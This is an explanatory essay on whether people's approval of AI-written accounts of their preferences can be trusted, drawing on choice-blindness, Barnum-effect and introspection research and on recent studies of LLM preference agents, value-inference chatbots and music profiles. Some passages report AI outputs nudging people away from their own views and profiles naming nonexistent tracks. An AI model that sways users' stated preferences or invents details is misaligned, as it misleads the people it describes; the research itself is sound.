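People probably miss some swaps and notice others without saying so, in proportions that depend on the material. Familiarity probably matters a good deal. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children chose between brands of chocolate they already knew and detected about 85% of the swaps. A user's taste in hotels is familiar to them, more like a favourite chocolate than a stranger's face, which is encouraging for a company that relies on endorsement. But the user may never have thought about whether "quiet over convenience" describes that taste.

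Vogel explains detection as the product of a signal that something is wrong and a judgement about where the problem lies. In the uninformed group, people who had seen more ordinary trials before the first swap were less likely to detect it, presumably because the computer had been reliable so far.

People can also reject an accurate account of what they prefer. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people dragged a cursor to the face they preferred. On some trials the computer forced the cursor towards the other face and then showed people the face they had wanted. They rejected it 59% of the time, with high confidence. They seem to have reasoned that if the movement had gone wrong, the result must be wrong too. A user who distrusts how an assistant arrived at a description may likewise reject an accurate one.

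### What a guided description of the choice does

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, suspected that people in choice blindness experiments had not consulted their memory. They repeated the card version with 30 management and engineering students, using photographs from the Lund group and three swaps per person. They followed the original procedure for two of the swaps. For the third, they returned the photograph face down and interviewed the student for 17 to 45 minutes before letting them turn it over.

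The interviewer first asked the student to recall the moment of choosing, hearing the question again and seeing the two photographs as they had seen them then. The interviewer then went through the choice step by step, asking questions such as what the student had looked at first, what happened next, and how they had known they had decided. The interviewer never asked why the student chose the face, because that question tends to produce justifications and generalities, and never suggested anything about what either face looked like.

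Students detected 20 of 25 swaps after the interview, compared with 16 of 48 without it. After the interview, they had gone much longer without seeing the face, so one would have expected them to do worse.

That 80% rate needs some qualification because it includes 12 swaps that students identified only in the debriefing at the end, nine readily and three with more difficulty. They objected to only eight of the 25 swaps as soon as they turned the photograph over. Counting only immediate objections, the rates were 32% with the interview and 10% without. The interviewer also knew which photographs were swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the original experiments worked the same way and that the transcripts show no hints about the faces, but a transcript can't show a change in tone or expression.

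The interview may also have helped because the student had only their memory of the face to describe. Students who answered in the usual way had the wrong face in front of them, and Petitmengin and colleagues think these students mostly commented on what they could see. Reading "You value quiet over convenience" and then trying to remember whether it is true puts a user in much the same position as those students.

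The swaps that students missed after an interview all followed choices they had made by feeling, such as by imagining talking to the woman in the photograph, without comparing the features of the two faces. There were only a handful of these cases, so the pattern may not hold up. If it does, people may find it hardest to check descriptions of the choices they make on instinct, because those choices leave them with nothing to check against.

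Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can find out with help. Their results support the more limited claim that when people accept the swap, they often still have a memory that contradicts it.

### How well people can state what they care about

Remembering a face is very different from knowing that one cares more about quiet than about convenience. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested the latter in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two rental homes, each described in a table with nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. Another group did the same with real films, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked.

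To check these reports, the researchers needed to estimate from the choices alone how much weight each person had given to each attribute. They started from a standard model in which the value of an option is a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here each x is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute, from −1 to 1. The model then turns the difference in value between homes A and B into a probability of choosing A:

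P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(V_A − V_B)))

The number b measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. When b is 0, they choose at random.

Suppose someone cares only about quiet, with a weight of 0.8, and closeness to the station, with a weight of 0.2. Home A scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.1 for closeness, so its value is 0.74. Home B scores 0.3 for quiet and 1.0 for closeness, so its value is 0.44. If b is 4, the model predicts that this person will choose A about 77% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain the 100 choices.

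However, many people don't weigh up every attribute like this. Some go by a single attribute. Others ignore some attributes and treat the rest as equally important. People may also consider only which home is better on each attribute, and not by how much. These shortcuts can combine, so Morris and colleagues fitted six versions of the model to each person's choices. They then averaged the weights across the versions, giving more influence to those that were more probable given the choices, with a built-in penalty for more flexible versions. The procedure almost perfectly recovered the known weights of simulated choosers. The full weighted sum was the best fit for only 40% of the real participants. Much of the earlier research had assumed that everyone chose that way, which probably made people look less self-aware than they were.

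For each participant, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine weights the person reported and the nine weights fitted to that person's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without such participants the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

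High accuracy doesn't by itself refute Nisbett and Wilson, because people could have worked out their weights by thinking back over their choices, as a stranger could. To test this, Morris and colleagues had strangers each watch all 100 choices of one earlier participant and then try to report that person's weights. Only these observers were offered a bonus for accuracy, yet their average correlations were lower than the choosers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers knew something about themselves that wasn't visible in their choices. That knowledge may have come from introspection, or from things the observers couldn't know, such as a memory of once living in a tiny flat.

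A travel assistant that has only a user's bookings is in a similar position to these observers, except that real bookings are much messier than 100 choices in a table. A computer model may well infer more from bookings than a person would. Even so, the observers' results suggest that users know things about their own priorities that are worth asking about.

People may be less accurate in everyday life than in these experiments, where the tables listed every attribute, the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, and the questions came soon afterwards. Accuracy also varied widely between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted accuracy, including people's own ratings of their self-insight. A company therefore can't identify its more reliable users by asking whether they know themselves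 well.

### Stating a preference and approving a statement of it

Morris and colleagues' participants saw a list of attributes and stated how much weight each one had carried, without seeing anyone else's suggestion. The user of a travel assistant, by contrast, reads a sentence the assistant has already written and decides whether to accept it.

To produce a weight for traffic noise, people have to ask themselves how much they cared about it. They can approve a sentence about noise without doing this, because they only have to find nothing wrong with the sentence. So approving a statement accurately isn't necessarily easier than producing a weight, even though recognising a right answer is often easier than coming up with one.

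These studies don't show how often people would accept a wrong set of weights, because no participant was shown one and given the chance to accept it. The choice blindness experiments do offer people something wrong to accept, though usually only a single choice or answer. Together, the two kinds of study make it likely that people know a fair amount about their preferences but don't always use that knowledge when someone gives them a description. People's knowledge of their preferences is therefore a reason to ask for them directly, but it doesn't make their approval of someone else's description equally trustworthy.

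### Errors people miss and errors they let pass

Suppose the assistant's sentence about quiet is wrong for two users. One finds it plausible and clicks "that's right" without thinking of the three noisy hotels by the station that she chose and enjoyed. The other thinks "that's not really me", but supposes he must have ticked a box somewhere and clicks the same button to get to his booking. The company stores the same false endorsement for both users.

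The first user needs to think about particular bookings before she sees the assistant's description, as Petitmengin and colleagues' students thought about the moment of choosing before they turned over the photograph. A more prominent "this is wrong" button would not help her, because she has no objection to make. Few people would sit through a long interview about their hotels, but the assistant could ask about two or three past trips, and what decided each one, before showing its description. Nobody has yet shown that such a short version works.

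The second user already remembers enough, but he needs objecting to be as easy as agreeing, and some reason to think the company wants to hear about mistakes. Grassi and colleagues similarly recommend designing experiments so that people who speak up are no worse off than people who stay silent. A button for each statement would help, as would a question that assumes there are some errors, such as "which of these is least like you?"

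A warning about mistakes could help both users, so if corrections rose after a warning, the company still wouldn't know which problem it had. It could learn more by going back to users who had approved a description it now knew to be partly wrong, and asking them which statements were mistaken. If they marked the false statements as mistaken much more often than the accurate ones, many of them had probably either noticed the errors and let them pass, or known enough to catch them if prompted to compare. If they couldn't tell the two apart, an easier way to object would not have helped.

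Some users will notice an error and not mind it, like the participant whose choice between two photographs was 50:50. Their "yes" does little harm if the company takes it to mean that either kind of hotel would do, but it does harm them if the company records a firm preference for quiet and stops showing them hotels near the station.

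## Why do people accept descriptions that are generic or made up?

In choice blindness experiments, researchers give someone the wrong photograph and see whether they object. But a user can also approve a description that is accurate but would fit almost anyone. If the travel assistant had written "You like a clean room and hate being overcharged", nearly every user would click "that's right", and nearly all of them would be correct. The Barnum effect is people's tendency to rate a generic statement like this as a good description of themselves in particular. It is named after the circus owner P. T. Barnum, whose recipe for success was supposedly to have something for everyone.

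### Forer's classroom demonstration

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes meeting a graphologist in a nightclub who read people's characters from their handwriting. The graphologist cited his clients' agreement with his readings as proof that his method worked. Forer, a clinical psychologist, replied that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded. He called this way of checking a description, by asking the person described whether it is right, "personal validation", and complained that clinicians relied on it too.

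Forer tested the idea on his introductory psychology class. The students had heard about a personality test he had devised, which asked about things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes, and they wanted to take it. Thirty-nine did. A week later, he gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches were identical, and most of their 13 statements came from a newsstand astrology book. The class had a quiz that day, so he could seat the students two places apart without making them suspicious.

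The students rated the test and the sketch from 0 to 5, and both averaged 4.3. They then marked each of the 13 statements true, false or uncertain, marking an average of 10.2 true. All but one accepted "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", but only 12 accepted "Some of your aspirations tend to be pretty unrealistic".

The students did not accept everything, but their overall ratings were more generous than their answers about individual statements. Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, though only two in the class had marked every statement true. The number of statements a student accepted was related to their rating of the sketch, but not to their rating of the test. The most critical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2 but the test a 4. Forer concluded that once a description matches people well enough, they tend to approve all of it, along with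 the method that supposedly produced it. He also thought that overall ratings mislead more than ratings of individual statements, which is a reason not to put a single "that's right" button under a whole paragraph.

Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to recall the ratings they had given. Half of those who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower number. A company that later asks users how strongly they had agreed with an account may therefore get inaccurate answers, especially if the account has since turned out to be wrong.

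Forer's class was small and the students were judging their own teacher's test, but the result has held up with far more people. *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports on 2,269 psychology students who took a fake test online. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% said they would be willing to use it as psychologists.

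### Accurate but uninformative

Forer's main objection to personal validation was that a description can be true of someone without distinguishing them from other people, which would hold even if his students had judged themselves perfectly. He compared this to having two eyes, which doesn't distinguish one vertebrate from another. Nearly everyone has nearly every psychological trait to some degree, and people differ in how strong each trait is. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" leaves out how strong the tendency is, so it is true of both mildly and severely self-critical students. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in their review of later research, *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, likewise reject the idea that people accept such statements only because they are gullible. Many of the statements do fit, and readers have nothing to compare them with.

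Research on how accurately people judge each other's personalities has a way to separate these two kinds of fit. The psychologist Jeremy Biesanz set out the usual formula in 2010, in what he called the social accuracy model. Applied to an AI's account of someone's preferences, it is:

Aₖ = a + n·Mₖ + d·(Pₖ − Mₖ) + eₖ

Here k stands for one preference, such as quiet. Aₖ is how strong the account makes that preference, Mₖ is how strong it is in the average person, and Pₖ is how strong it is in this person, measured independently of the account. The term a is a constant, and eₖ is whatever the formula leaves unexplained. The number n measures how closely the account follows the average person. The number d, the account's distinctive accuracy, measures how well it follows the ways this person differs from the average. If d is 0, the account contains nothing about this person in particular. If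 d is 1, it captures the differences at full strength, and if d is negative, it reverses them.

Suppose a hotel company measures how much its guests care about six things, each on a scale from 1 to 7. One guest is exactly average on four of them, but she cares much more than average about quiet and much less about being near the station.

| | Average guest | This user | Generic account | Backwards account |
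|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Comfortable bed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Near the station | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Quiet | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Swimming pool | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nightclub | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The generic account repeats the average guest's ratings, so n is 1 and d is 0. Yet its six ratings have a correlation of 0.87 with the user's, which would look excellent if the company reported nothing else. The backwards account has a d of −0.5 because it gets the direction of both differences wrong, but its correlation is still 0.71 because it is right about beds and nightclubs. An account with ratings of 3 for the station and 5 for quiet would have a d of 0.5 and a correlation of 0.97. That correlation is only 0.10 higher than the generic account's, but this is the only one of the three accounts that would help the company choose a hotel for her in particular, rather than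 one it would choose for anybody.

If the user approves the generic account, she is mostly right to do so. The company is mistaken if it takes her approval as a sign that the assistant has learned something about her. The remedies for choice blindness don't help much here, because a user who carefully recalls each of her last ten trips before answering will find that she wanted a clean room every time.

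The value of d depends on whose average the company uses. If an assistant guessed everything from a user's age and country, its d might be positive compared with all guests but 0 compared with guests of the same age and country. Some accounts clearly do contain distinctive information. Spotify's taste profiles, for example, can't all have been generic, because swapping a listener's profile for a stranger's noticeably changed the predictions.

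### What makes people accept a description

Vague statements are easy to accept because readers can supply their own meaning. Some also cover both possibilities, such as the statement in Forer's sketch that the reader is sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved, which 34 of his 39 students marked true. Dickson and Kelly remark that few people would accept a specific statement such as that they have one brown eye and one grey.

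People also accept a description more readily when they think someone wrote it for them. In several of the experiments that Dickson and Kelly review, researchers gave everyone the same text but told some participants that it was about them and others that it was generally true of people. Those who thought it was about them usually rated it more accurate, though two studies found no reliable difference. An AI's account of a user's preferences always has this advantage because it is presented as a description of that user.

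Asking people whether a description fits them as individuals, not just whether it is accurate, may reduce the problem. In a 1977 study by Roger Greene, students rated a generic description as accurate, but when he asked whether it described them as unique individuals, they recognised that it would fit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene later found that students rated generic feedback as more accurate than their real test results, but less individual. Students also rated it as less individual than deliberately wrong feedback, so a description can seem individual and still be wrong. The question doesn't always work, either. In *Students' sophistication level and confidence in testing procedures*, Rutledge (1995) asked 35 students to rate a generic profile on both accuracy and individuality, and those who rated it as more accurate also tended to rate it as more individual (a correlation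 of 0.76).

People accept flattering descriptions more readily than unflattering ones in nearly all the studies that Dickson and Kelly cover, but it is less clear that the flattery itself is responsible. "You are usually kind to your friends" is more pleasant to read than "You are usually cruel to your friends", but it is also true of more people. When Snyder and Shenkel took into account how often the statements were true of people in general, flattering profiles no longer had a reliable advantage.

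There is only weak evidence that the authority of the source matters a great deal. Dickson and Kelly don't combine the studies into an overall effect size, but most of the averages they list are close together. In one experiment, people rated a profile 4.6 whether it supposedly came from a graduate student or a clinical psychologist. In another comparison, profiles from untrained students averaged 4.05 and those from a psychologist 4.38, which was not a reliable difference. In a third, profiles averaged 3.48 when a computer or a psychologist had supposedly analysed the test and 2.37 when a fellow student had, but Dickson and Kelly report that this larger difference wasn't reliable either. People did accept unfavourable descriptions more readily from a high-status source. They accepted computer-scored profiles no more readily than handwritten ones, though the computers were those of the 1970s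 and early 1980s.

General trust in this kind of assessment may matter more than who carried it out. Rutledge's students had much more confidence in a psychologist with a doctorate than in a computer, but rated the profile about equally accurate whichever one had supposedly written it. Students with above-average confidence in all the sources rated it 86% accurate, compared with 72% for the rest. With 35 students, this evidence is only suggestive.

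### How people rate a description that is wrong

None of this shows how much of the acceptance is a mistake. Poškus (2014), in *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect*, tried to find out by comparing generic descriptions with real and false ones. In the study, 243 Lithuanian students completed a 240-item personality questionnaire. Two or three weeks later, each received one of four summaries at random: their real results, a flattering profile, a profile of an average person, or an inverted profile. The inverted profile described them as low on every trait where they had scored at or above the middle, and high on the others.

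The median rating was 6 out of 7 for the real, flattering and average profiles, and 5 for the inverted profiles. Students could therefore tell that something was wrong with the inverted profiles, and they rated them much lower than the real ones, by about one standard deviation. But a 5 is still on the "accurate" side of the scale, so if a company counted any rating above the midpoint as approval, the typical student with an inverted profile would have endorsed it.

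The inverted profiles were more wrong for some students than for others, which makes that 5 a little less alarming. A student who scored just above the middle for extraversion got a statement describing a strong introvert, which is an exaggeration but not the opposite of the truth. Students also rated their real results no higher than a description of an average person, which is more awkward for anyone who validates accounts by asking the people they describe.

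The students were more discriminating when they rated single statements. Among those who got the flattering profile, more conscientious students gave higher ratings to the statement that they were conscientious (a correlation of 0.57). The correlations were nearly as strong for extraversion and neuroticism and weaker for agreeableness, and there was no reliable correlation for openness. Poškus therefore divides acceptance into a justified part, which follows a person's actual traits, and a remainder, which is the Barnum effect proper. To separate the two, Poškus recommends asking people to rate each statement as well as the whole description.

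### Invented predictions from an AI

*Super-Intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would believe made-up statements about themselves that supposedly came from an AI. The 238 participants, recruited online, gave their time and place of birth, took a short personality test and played a game in which they invested 10,000 virtual dollars over ten rounds. They then read three predictions about their future investing, one supposedly based on astrology, one on their personality and one on an AI's analysis.

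The researchers had prepared all the predictions beforehand, and nothing a participant did affected them. Half the participants, chosen at random, were told that they made rational decisions, had a good grasp of their emotions and would earn above-average returns. The other half were told that they were impulsive and would do worse than average. For each prediction, everyone rated statements such as "The prediction describes me very well" from 1 to 7.

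Participants rated the AI's predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones and about as valid as the personality-based ones. Validity here combines how convincing and how accurate a prediction seemed. Lee and colleagues conclude that people generally found the invented predictions convincing, but their figure of 5.10 for the AI is a statistical estimate for women with a bachelor's degree who received the positive version.

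*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a thesis based on the same experiment, reports averages for all participants. Across the three sources, positive predictions averaged 4.89 for validity and 5.18 for how personal they seemed. Negative predictions averaged 3.70 on both, slightly below the midpoint of 4. So people tended to accept made-up predictions when they were flattering and to lean slightly against them when they weren't. This gap was about the same for the AI as for the other two sources.

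People who scored one standard deviation higher on belief in the paranormal rated the validity of the AI's predictions about 0.4 points higher, and those whose attitudes to AI were more positive by the same margin rated it about 0.35 points higher. People who were more interested in their own investing behaviour believed the predictions more, whatever the source, while conscientious and older people believed them less. Neither a taste for analytical thinking nor gullibility made a reliable difference, but participants described how gullible they were only after rating the predictions, when some may not have wanted to admit it.

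People who believed the astrological prediction also tended to believe the AI's, which Lee and colleagues describe as a kind of "rational superstition". A simpler explanation is that the predictions were so similar. In the examples they print, all three are almost word for word the same after the opening sentences, so someone who already saw herself as a level-headed investor had the same reason to agree with each, whether or not she believed in astrology or AI.

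The experiment also can't show how many people were wrong to agree, because nobody checked whether the participants were rational or impulsive investors. Perhaps most of them were fairly careful with money, and the positive predictions were more popular partly because they were more often true. The older research on flattery has the same problem.

No AI analysed anyone's game, so the results reflect what people in 2024 were ready to believe about AI in general. No direct replication seems to have appeared since. People have better reason to believe an assistant that has actually read two years of their messages. It can also mention real details, such as a trip to Lisbon, which might make a generic conclusion harder to recognise as generic.

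More recent evidence on how credulous people are is mixed. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people made the same kind of choice five times while an AI tried to predict what they would do. Its predictions followed a fixed policy that did not adapt to the person. Participants estimated its accuracy at 57.6% on average, well short of complete trust, and their estimates changed little from round to round.

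People who ask chatbots to tell their fortunes seem easier to impress. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) examined users' posts about the practice and found that the most common emotional reaction, in 34% of posts, was surprise that a prediction had matched reality. Many users treated the match as validation and took the results more seriously afterwards, as the graphologist's clients had. But users have more reason to post about a striking success than a failure, so the posts probably overstate how often the predictions impressed users.

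## Do people's ratings of AI-written accounts agree with independent checks?

Forer's students rated text that wasn't about them in particular, and so did the people who read invented predictions about their investing. An AI system that has read someone's messages or survey answers may write an account that deserves a high rating. Checking this requires comparing the person's rating with an independent measure of accuracy. Three recent studies did so for agents that answer questions about home energy, charts of people's values, and descriptions of their taste in music.

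### Approving an agent before it has answered

Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the UK to build AI agents that would answer questions about household energy as those people would. Each agent was a language model with a written description of one person. Participants filled in a survey about their values, personality, home and finances, and GPT-5 used their answers to draft the description. In an hour-long video interview, they corrected the draft and added to it. They then answered two or three questions about energy aloud, saw how the agent had answered the same questions, and said where it had gone wrong. If the mismatch was large, the model revised the description and, when time allowed, the agent answered again.

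Participants read the descriptions critically. One, described as environmentally responsible, said that "whether I really am is another matter". Another wanted the agent to know that they would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

In a follow-up survey, the 12 participants answered questions about five new situations set in 2035. One question was whether all electric cars should charge 25% more slowly when renewable power is scarce for a week or more. Participants also rated whether their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. Ten strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. None had seen how their agent would answer the new questions.

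Some agents took the same side as their participant on every question, while others took the opposite side on nearly all of them. Only one case had an agent and its participant strongly on opposite sides. Agreement was good on questions where most participants thought alike and poor where they were split. An agent that ignored its description and gave the most popular answer would have produced the same pattern, and Fell remarks that the agents did better when the description mattered less.

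The agents also differed from participants in consistent ways. Participants sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", but no agent did, and the agents gave more "strong" answers. When asked how big a discount, from 0 to 10 pence a unit, they would want from a school selling its spare solar power, participants gave widely varying answers, while the agents' answers clustered around the middle. Whenever a participant and an agent took opposite sides on slower car charging, the agent was in favour and the participant against. The interviews hadn't covered electric cars, so the agents based their answers on "core values" and the needs of the grid. The participants who objected worried about needing their car in a hurry.

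The agents' similarity to one another fits with a much larger study, *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025). It drew on over 110,000 choices by 1,000 Facebook users, had GPT-4o choose between pages on their behalf, and also concluded that AI agents make people's choices less distinctive and less varied.

All 12 agents initially favoured cheaper energy for people on benefits, including the agents of participants who didn't. Fell could see this only by looking at them together. No participant could have noticed it from their own interview, because someone who favoured the idea would conclude that their agent understood them. The agents of participants who didn't favour it kept supporting it until their descriptions said outright that the person preferred other kinds of help. One agent corrected in this way then opposed a new proposal for a cheaper tariff, although its participant was neutral about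 it.

### The "overtrust engine"

Fell suggests that building the agents together encouraged people to trust the agents too much, and calls this an "overtrust engine". One part is the brief testing. If an answer was badly off, the participant helped fix it, so most people finished the interview having just watched their agent get something right. Another part is the Barnum effect, which may have been stronger than usual because participants had seen their own details go into the description.

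The other two parts concern what people wanted to be true. Participants were pleased when the agent's answers matched theirs and disappointed when they didn't, perhaps because they had helped to make the agent, and they may have remembered the successes more readily. The agents also tended to sound more considerate than the participants had. One participant wanted cheaper energy for poorer households to depend on the time of day, partly so that people wouldn't watch television all day. The agent pointed out that these households might struggle to change when they use power. The participant decided that it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want", and counted the answer as a success even though it didn't match their own.

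Four participants described an agent's answer as better than their own, and some changed their view to match. One had opposed automatic control of appliances, but concluded after reading the agent's answer that their real objection was to control by a third party. The participant may have meant this all along, or may have had no settled view until the agent supplied one. Fell points out that an agent and a person can come to agree because the agent changes position, the person does, or both do. A high rating doesn't show which of these happened.

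The evidence that taking part caused the trust is weak. Fell had no comparison group of people who received a finished agent without helping to build it, and didn't measure the four parts separately. Politeness may also explain some of the ratings, since the researcher who sent the survey had spent an hour building the agent with each participant.

Some participants' doubts also didn't show up in their ratings. Fell classed eight participants as positive about their agent, two as mid-range and two as critical, based on comments at the end of the interviews. One critical participant put the agent at "about 75%" and said of the rest that they "would definitely not want to go with that". But only two people chose anything below "strongly agree" in the survey, so at least two of the four mid-range or critical participants must have chosen "strongly agree".

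Fell avoids claiming that the agents were less accurate than participants believed. Few people have a settled view on how fast cars should charge in 2035, and someone might answer differently a week later, so the new questions provide no stable "ground truth". Nobody measured how often participants would have repeated their own answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the mismatch came from the agents' errors. But changeable opinions don't explain all of it, because an agent that accurately represented an undecided person would sometimes have given an undecided answer, and none ever did.

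### Values inferred from a month of chat

Yun and colleagues had a firmer check for the 20 people who chatted with their bot for a month, because these participants also filled in a 57-item values questionnaire. The bot, called Day, behaved like a friend and had no instructions to ask about values. Participants sent it 159 messages on average. A second model read the conversations and predicted each person's answers to the questionnaire, and the researchers compared these predictions with the person's own answers. Each item describes someone to whom something matters, such as being wealthy, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The answers give scores for 19 values.

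By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Someone could believe that about AI in general while thinking that the AI had misjudged them. Participants' choice between two charts of their values is more informative, because the charts were unlabelled. Fifteen people (75%) picked the chart based on their own questionnaire, and five preferred the model's. If everyone had guessed, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so people could probably tell the charts apart, though not reliably.

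The five who picked the model's chart may have been right, because a questionnaire is also a self-description and contains errors of its own. One of the five had misread some of the questions, and another thought she had given too many answers in the middle of the scale.

The model gave exactly the same answer as the person 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. The higher figure is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who answered 5 to every question would be within a point of every 4, 5 and 6. Yun and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance and counts big misses more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The results varied a great deal between values:

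| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Personal achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Caring for people close to you | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Wealth | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| A safe and stable society | 54.0% | 0.08 |
| Public image | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Forming your own ideas | 74.6% | 0.01 |

(The percentages imply 63 answers for each value, three more than 20 people would give, so the figures may include an extra person.)

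Like the generic hotel account, the last row shows a good match but little distinctive accuracy. Most likely, nearly everyone said that forming their own ideas mattered to them, and the model described nearly everyone that way. When people's answers barely differ, there are few differences to capture, so the low distinctive accuracy here is a less serious failure than the low figures for wealth or public image.

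### Reactions to deliberately wrong answers

Yun and colleagues also tested whether participants would reject wrong answers. They showed each person four unlabelled answers to each of five questions, such as what responsibility the wealthy have to society. Participants had written three of the questions themselves, as things they would ask a potential friend. The model based one answer on the person's chats and another on their questionnaire. The other two were foils, deliberately wrong or generic answers that an accurate judge should reject. For these, the model used either random values or what it took to be the opposite of the person's views.

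On a scale from 0 ("not like me at all") to 100 ("very much like me"), the answers drawn from chats averaged 77 and those drawn from the questionnaire 73. Answers based on random values averaged 51 and the opposite ones 35, so people clearly weren't accepting whatever they saw. But the random answers scored as high as 51 partly because they were pleasant and vague enough to suit almost anyone. The 77 should therefore be compared with 51 rather than with 0.

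Participants may also have rejected some answers because of how they sounded. The ratings combined an answer's content and its style, and the version drawn from chats imitated the person's writing style. For one participant, the imitation said "I gotta go with", while the opposite answer began its argument with "I would posit". The participant could have rejected the opposite answer for its wording, without considering the view it expressed.

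### Reading silence as indifference

Some of the model's clearest mistakes concerned things people had never talked about. One man had rated living in a secure and stable country a 5, but the model gave it a 2, on the grounds that this was "not really something I think about". When he read this, he began to doubt himself and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues describe this as a fluent explanation nudging him away from his own answer. They may be right, because people who have always lived in a stable country can care about it while rarely needing to think about it.

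The model sometimes matched a participant's rating even when the topic hadn't come up. Another man also gave national stability a 5, and the model inferred the same rating from his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school. At other times it made too much of a passing remark. It inferred that wealth mattered little to one participant partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, but he had rated wealth 5 out of 6. Because a woman had joked about being embarrassed to exist, it rated her desire to avoid shame a 6, with a stated confidence of 95%, though she had rated it a 3.

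A lack of examples was more informative in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, where a model rated how people communicate from their messages and meetings at work. When it found no example of someone snapping at colleagues, it gave them the lowest rating for anger, and participants tended to agree. Anger would probably have shown up in three months of messages, so its absence is decent evidence, whereas someone can care about national security for years without mentioning it in a chat with a friend.

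### Music profiles with strangers' profiles mixed in

Sguerra and colleagues tested recognition on a larger scale. They gave each of 64 Deezer employees 17 short profiles of musical taste, in random order, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well each profile matched their own taste. Twelve of the profiles described the employee, four written by each of three language models using the person's most-played artists and tracks over periods ranging from 30 days to a year. The other five described someone else.

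Employees rated their own profiles higher than the strangers'. Some people give high ratings to everything, so Sguerra and colleagues subtracted each person's median rating of the strangers' profiles from the ratings of their own. Someone who rates their own profile 6 and the strangers' profiles 5 gets a score of 1, while someone who rates their own 5 and the strangers' 2 gets a score of 3.

By this measure, it mattered which model wrote the profile but not how much listening history it covered. Llama's profiles did best. They were the longest, averaging 638 characters compared with 396 for Gemini's, and often named artists and tracks even though the prompt discouraged it. One employee preferred profiles that named artists they listened to. Another complained that many profiles mentioned nonexistent tracks or credited tracks to the wrong artist, especially in longer, more detailed profiles.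 Detail may therefore have made some profiles both more convincing and less accurate. But names also give readers something definite to check, so the higher ratings may have been deserved.

Subtracting the ratings of strangers' profiles doesn't rule out the possibility that people simply like the way Llama writes, whoever it is describing. The subtraction lowers all three models' ratings by the same amount, so a preference for Llama's style would still put it ahead. It would have been more informative to compare the ratings of each model's profiles of the employee with the ratings of that model's profiles of strangers.

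One employee's results show how much the writing can matter. All three models worked from the same 15 tracks, which included Latin pop, dance music and "Dog Music (Sleeping Music)". The employee gave Gemini's profile a 7 and the other two a 4. Gemini's profile suggested that the employee used some music to relax, Llama's presented the sleep music as part of the employee's taste, and DeepSeek's left it out.

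Ratings also depended on the music and the listener. Profiles with more rap got lower ratings and those with more metal got higher ones, even after adjusting for the listener's long-term taste and age. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models describe rap badly or had poor information about the tracks. People with narrow tastes gave higher ratings, probably because 15 tracks cover a narrow taste better than a broad one. Older listeners also gave higher ratings. A liking for popular music made no clear difference.

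### Do better-rated profiles recommend better music?

To check the profiles without relying on anyone's opinion, Sguerra and colleagues trained a small model to match profiles with tracks. For each person, they mixed ten tracks the person had played, none of them used to write the profile, with 1,000 the person hadn't played, and counted how many of the ten the model ranked in its top ten. Among profiles written by Llama or Gemini, those with higher ratings did slightly better on this test. There was no clear link between ratings and test results for profiles written by DeepSeek.

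Recommendation quality and people's ratings also varied with different factors. Profiles covering a longer period led to better recommendations for two of the three models but hardly changed people's ratings. The year-long profiles had an advantage in the recommendation test, though, because the test tracks came from the whole year. People who liked popular music got better recommendations but did not recognise themselves any more readily in their profiles.

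A weak link doesn't prove that the ratings were poor. A test with only ten tracks is noisy, and noise in either the test or the ratings weakens the link between them. The test also misses music that people love but seldom play, like one employee's carioca funk.

Sguerra and colleagues suggest that a company could write one profile for the listener to read and another for the recommendation system to use. That might well improve both profiles, but the listener's approval of the first would reveal even less about the one the system uses to choose their music.

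### When ratings can tell accounts apart

People were fairly good at noticing when an account was badly wrong or about someone else, but much worse at judging which plausible accounts were more accurate. Fell's agents ranged from nearly always wrong to always on the right side, yet 11 of the 12 participants agreed that theirs represented them well. Even if the one person who strongly disagreed had the worst agent, a company with only these ratings couldn't have told which of the others to rely on.

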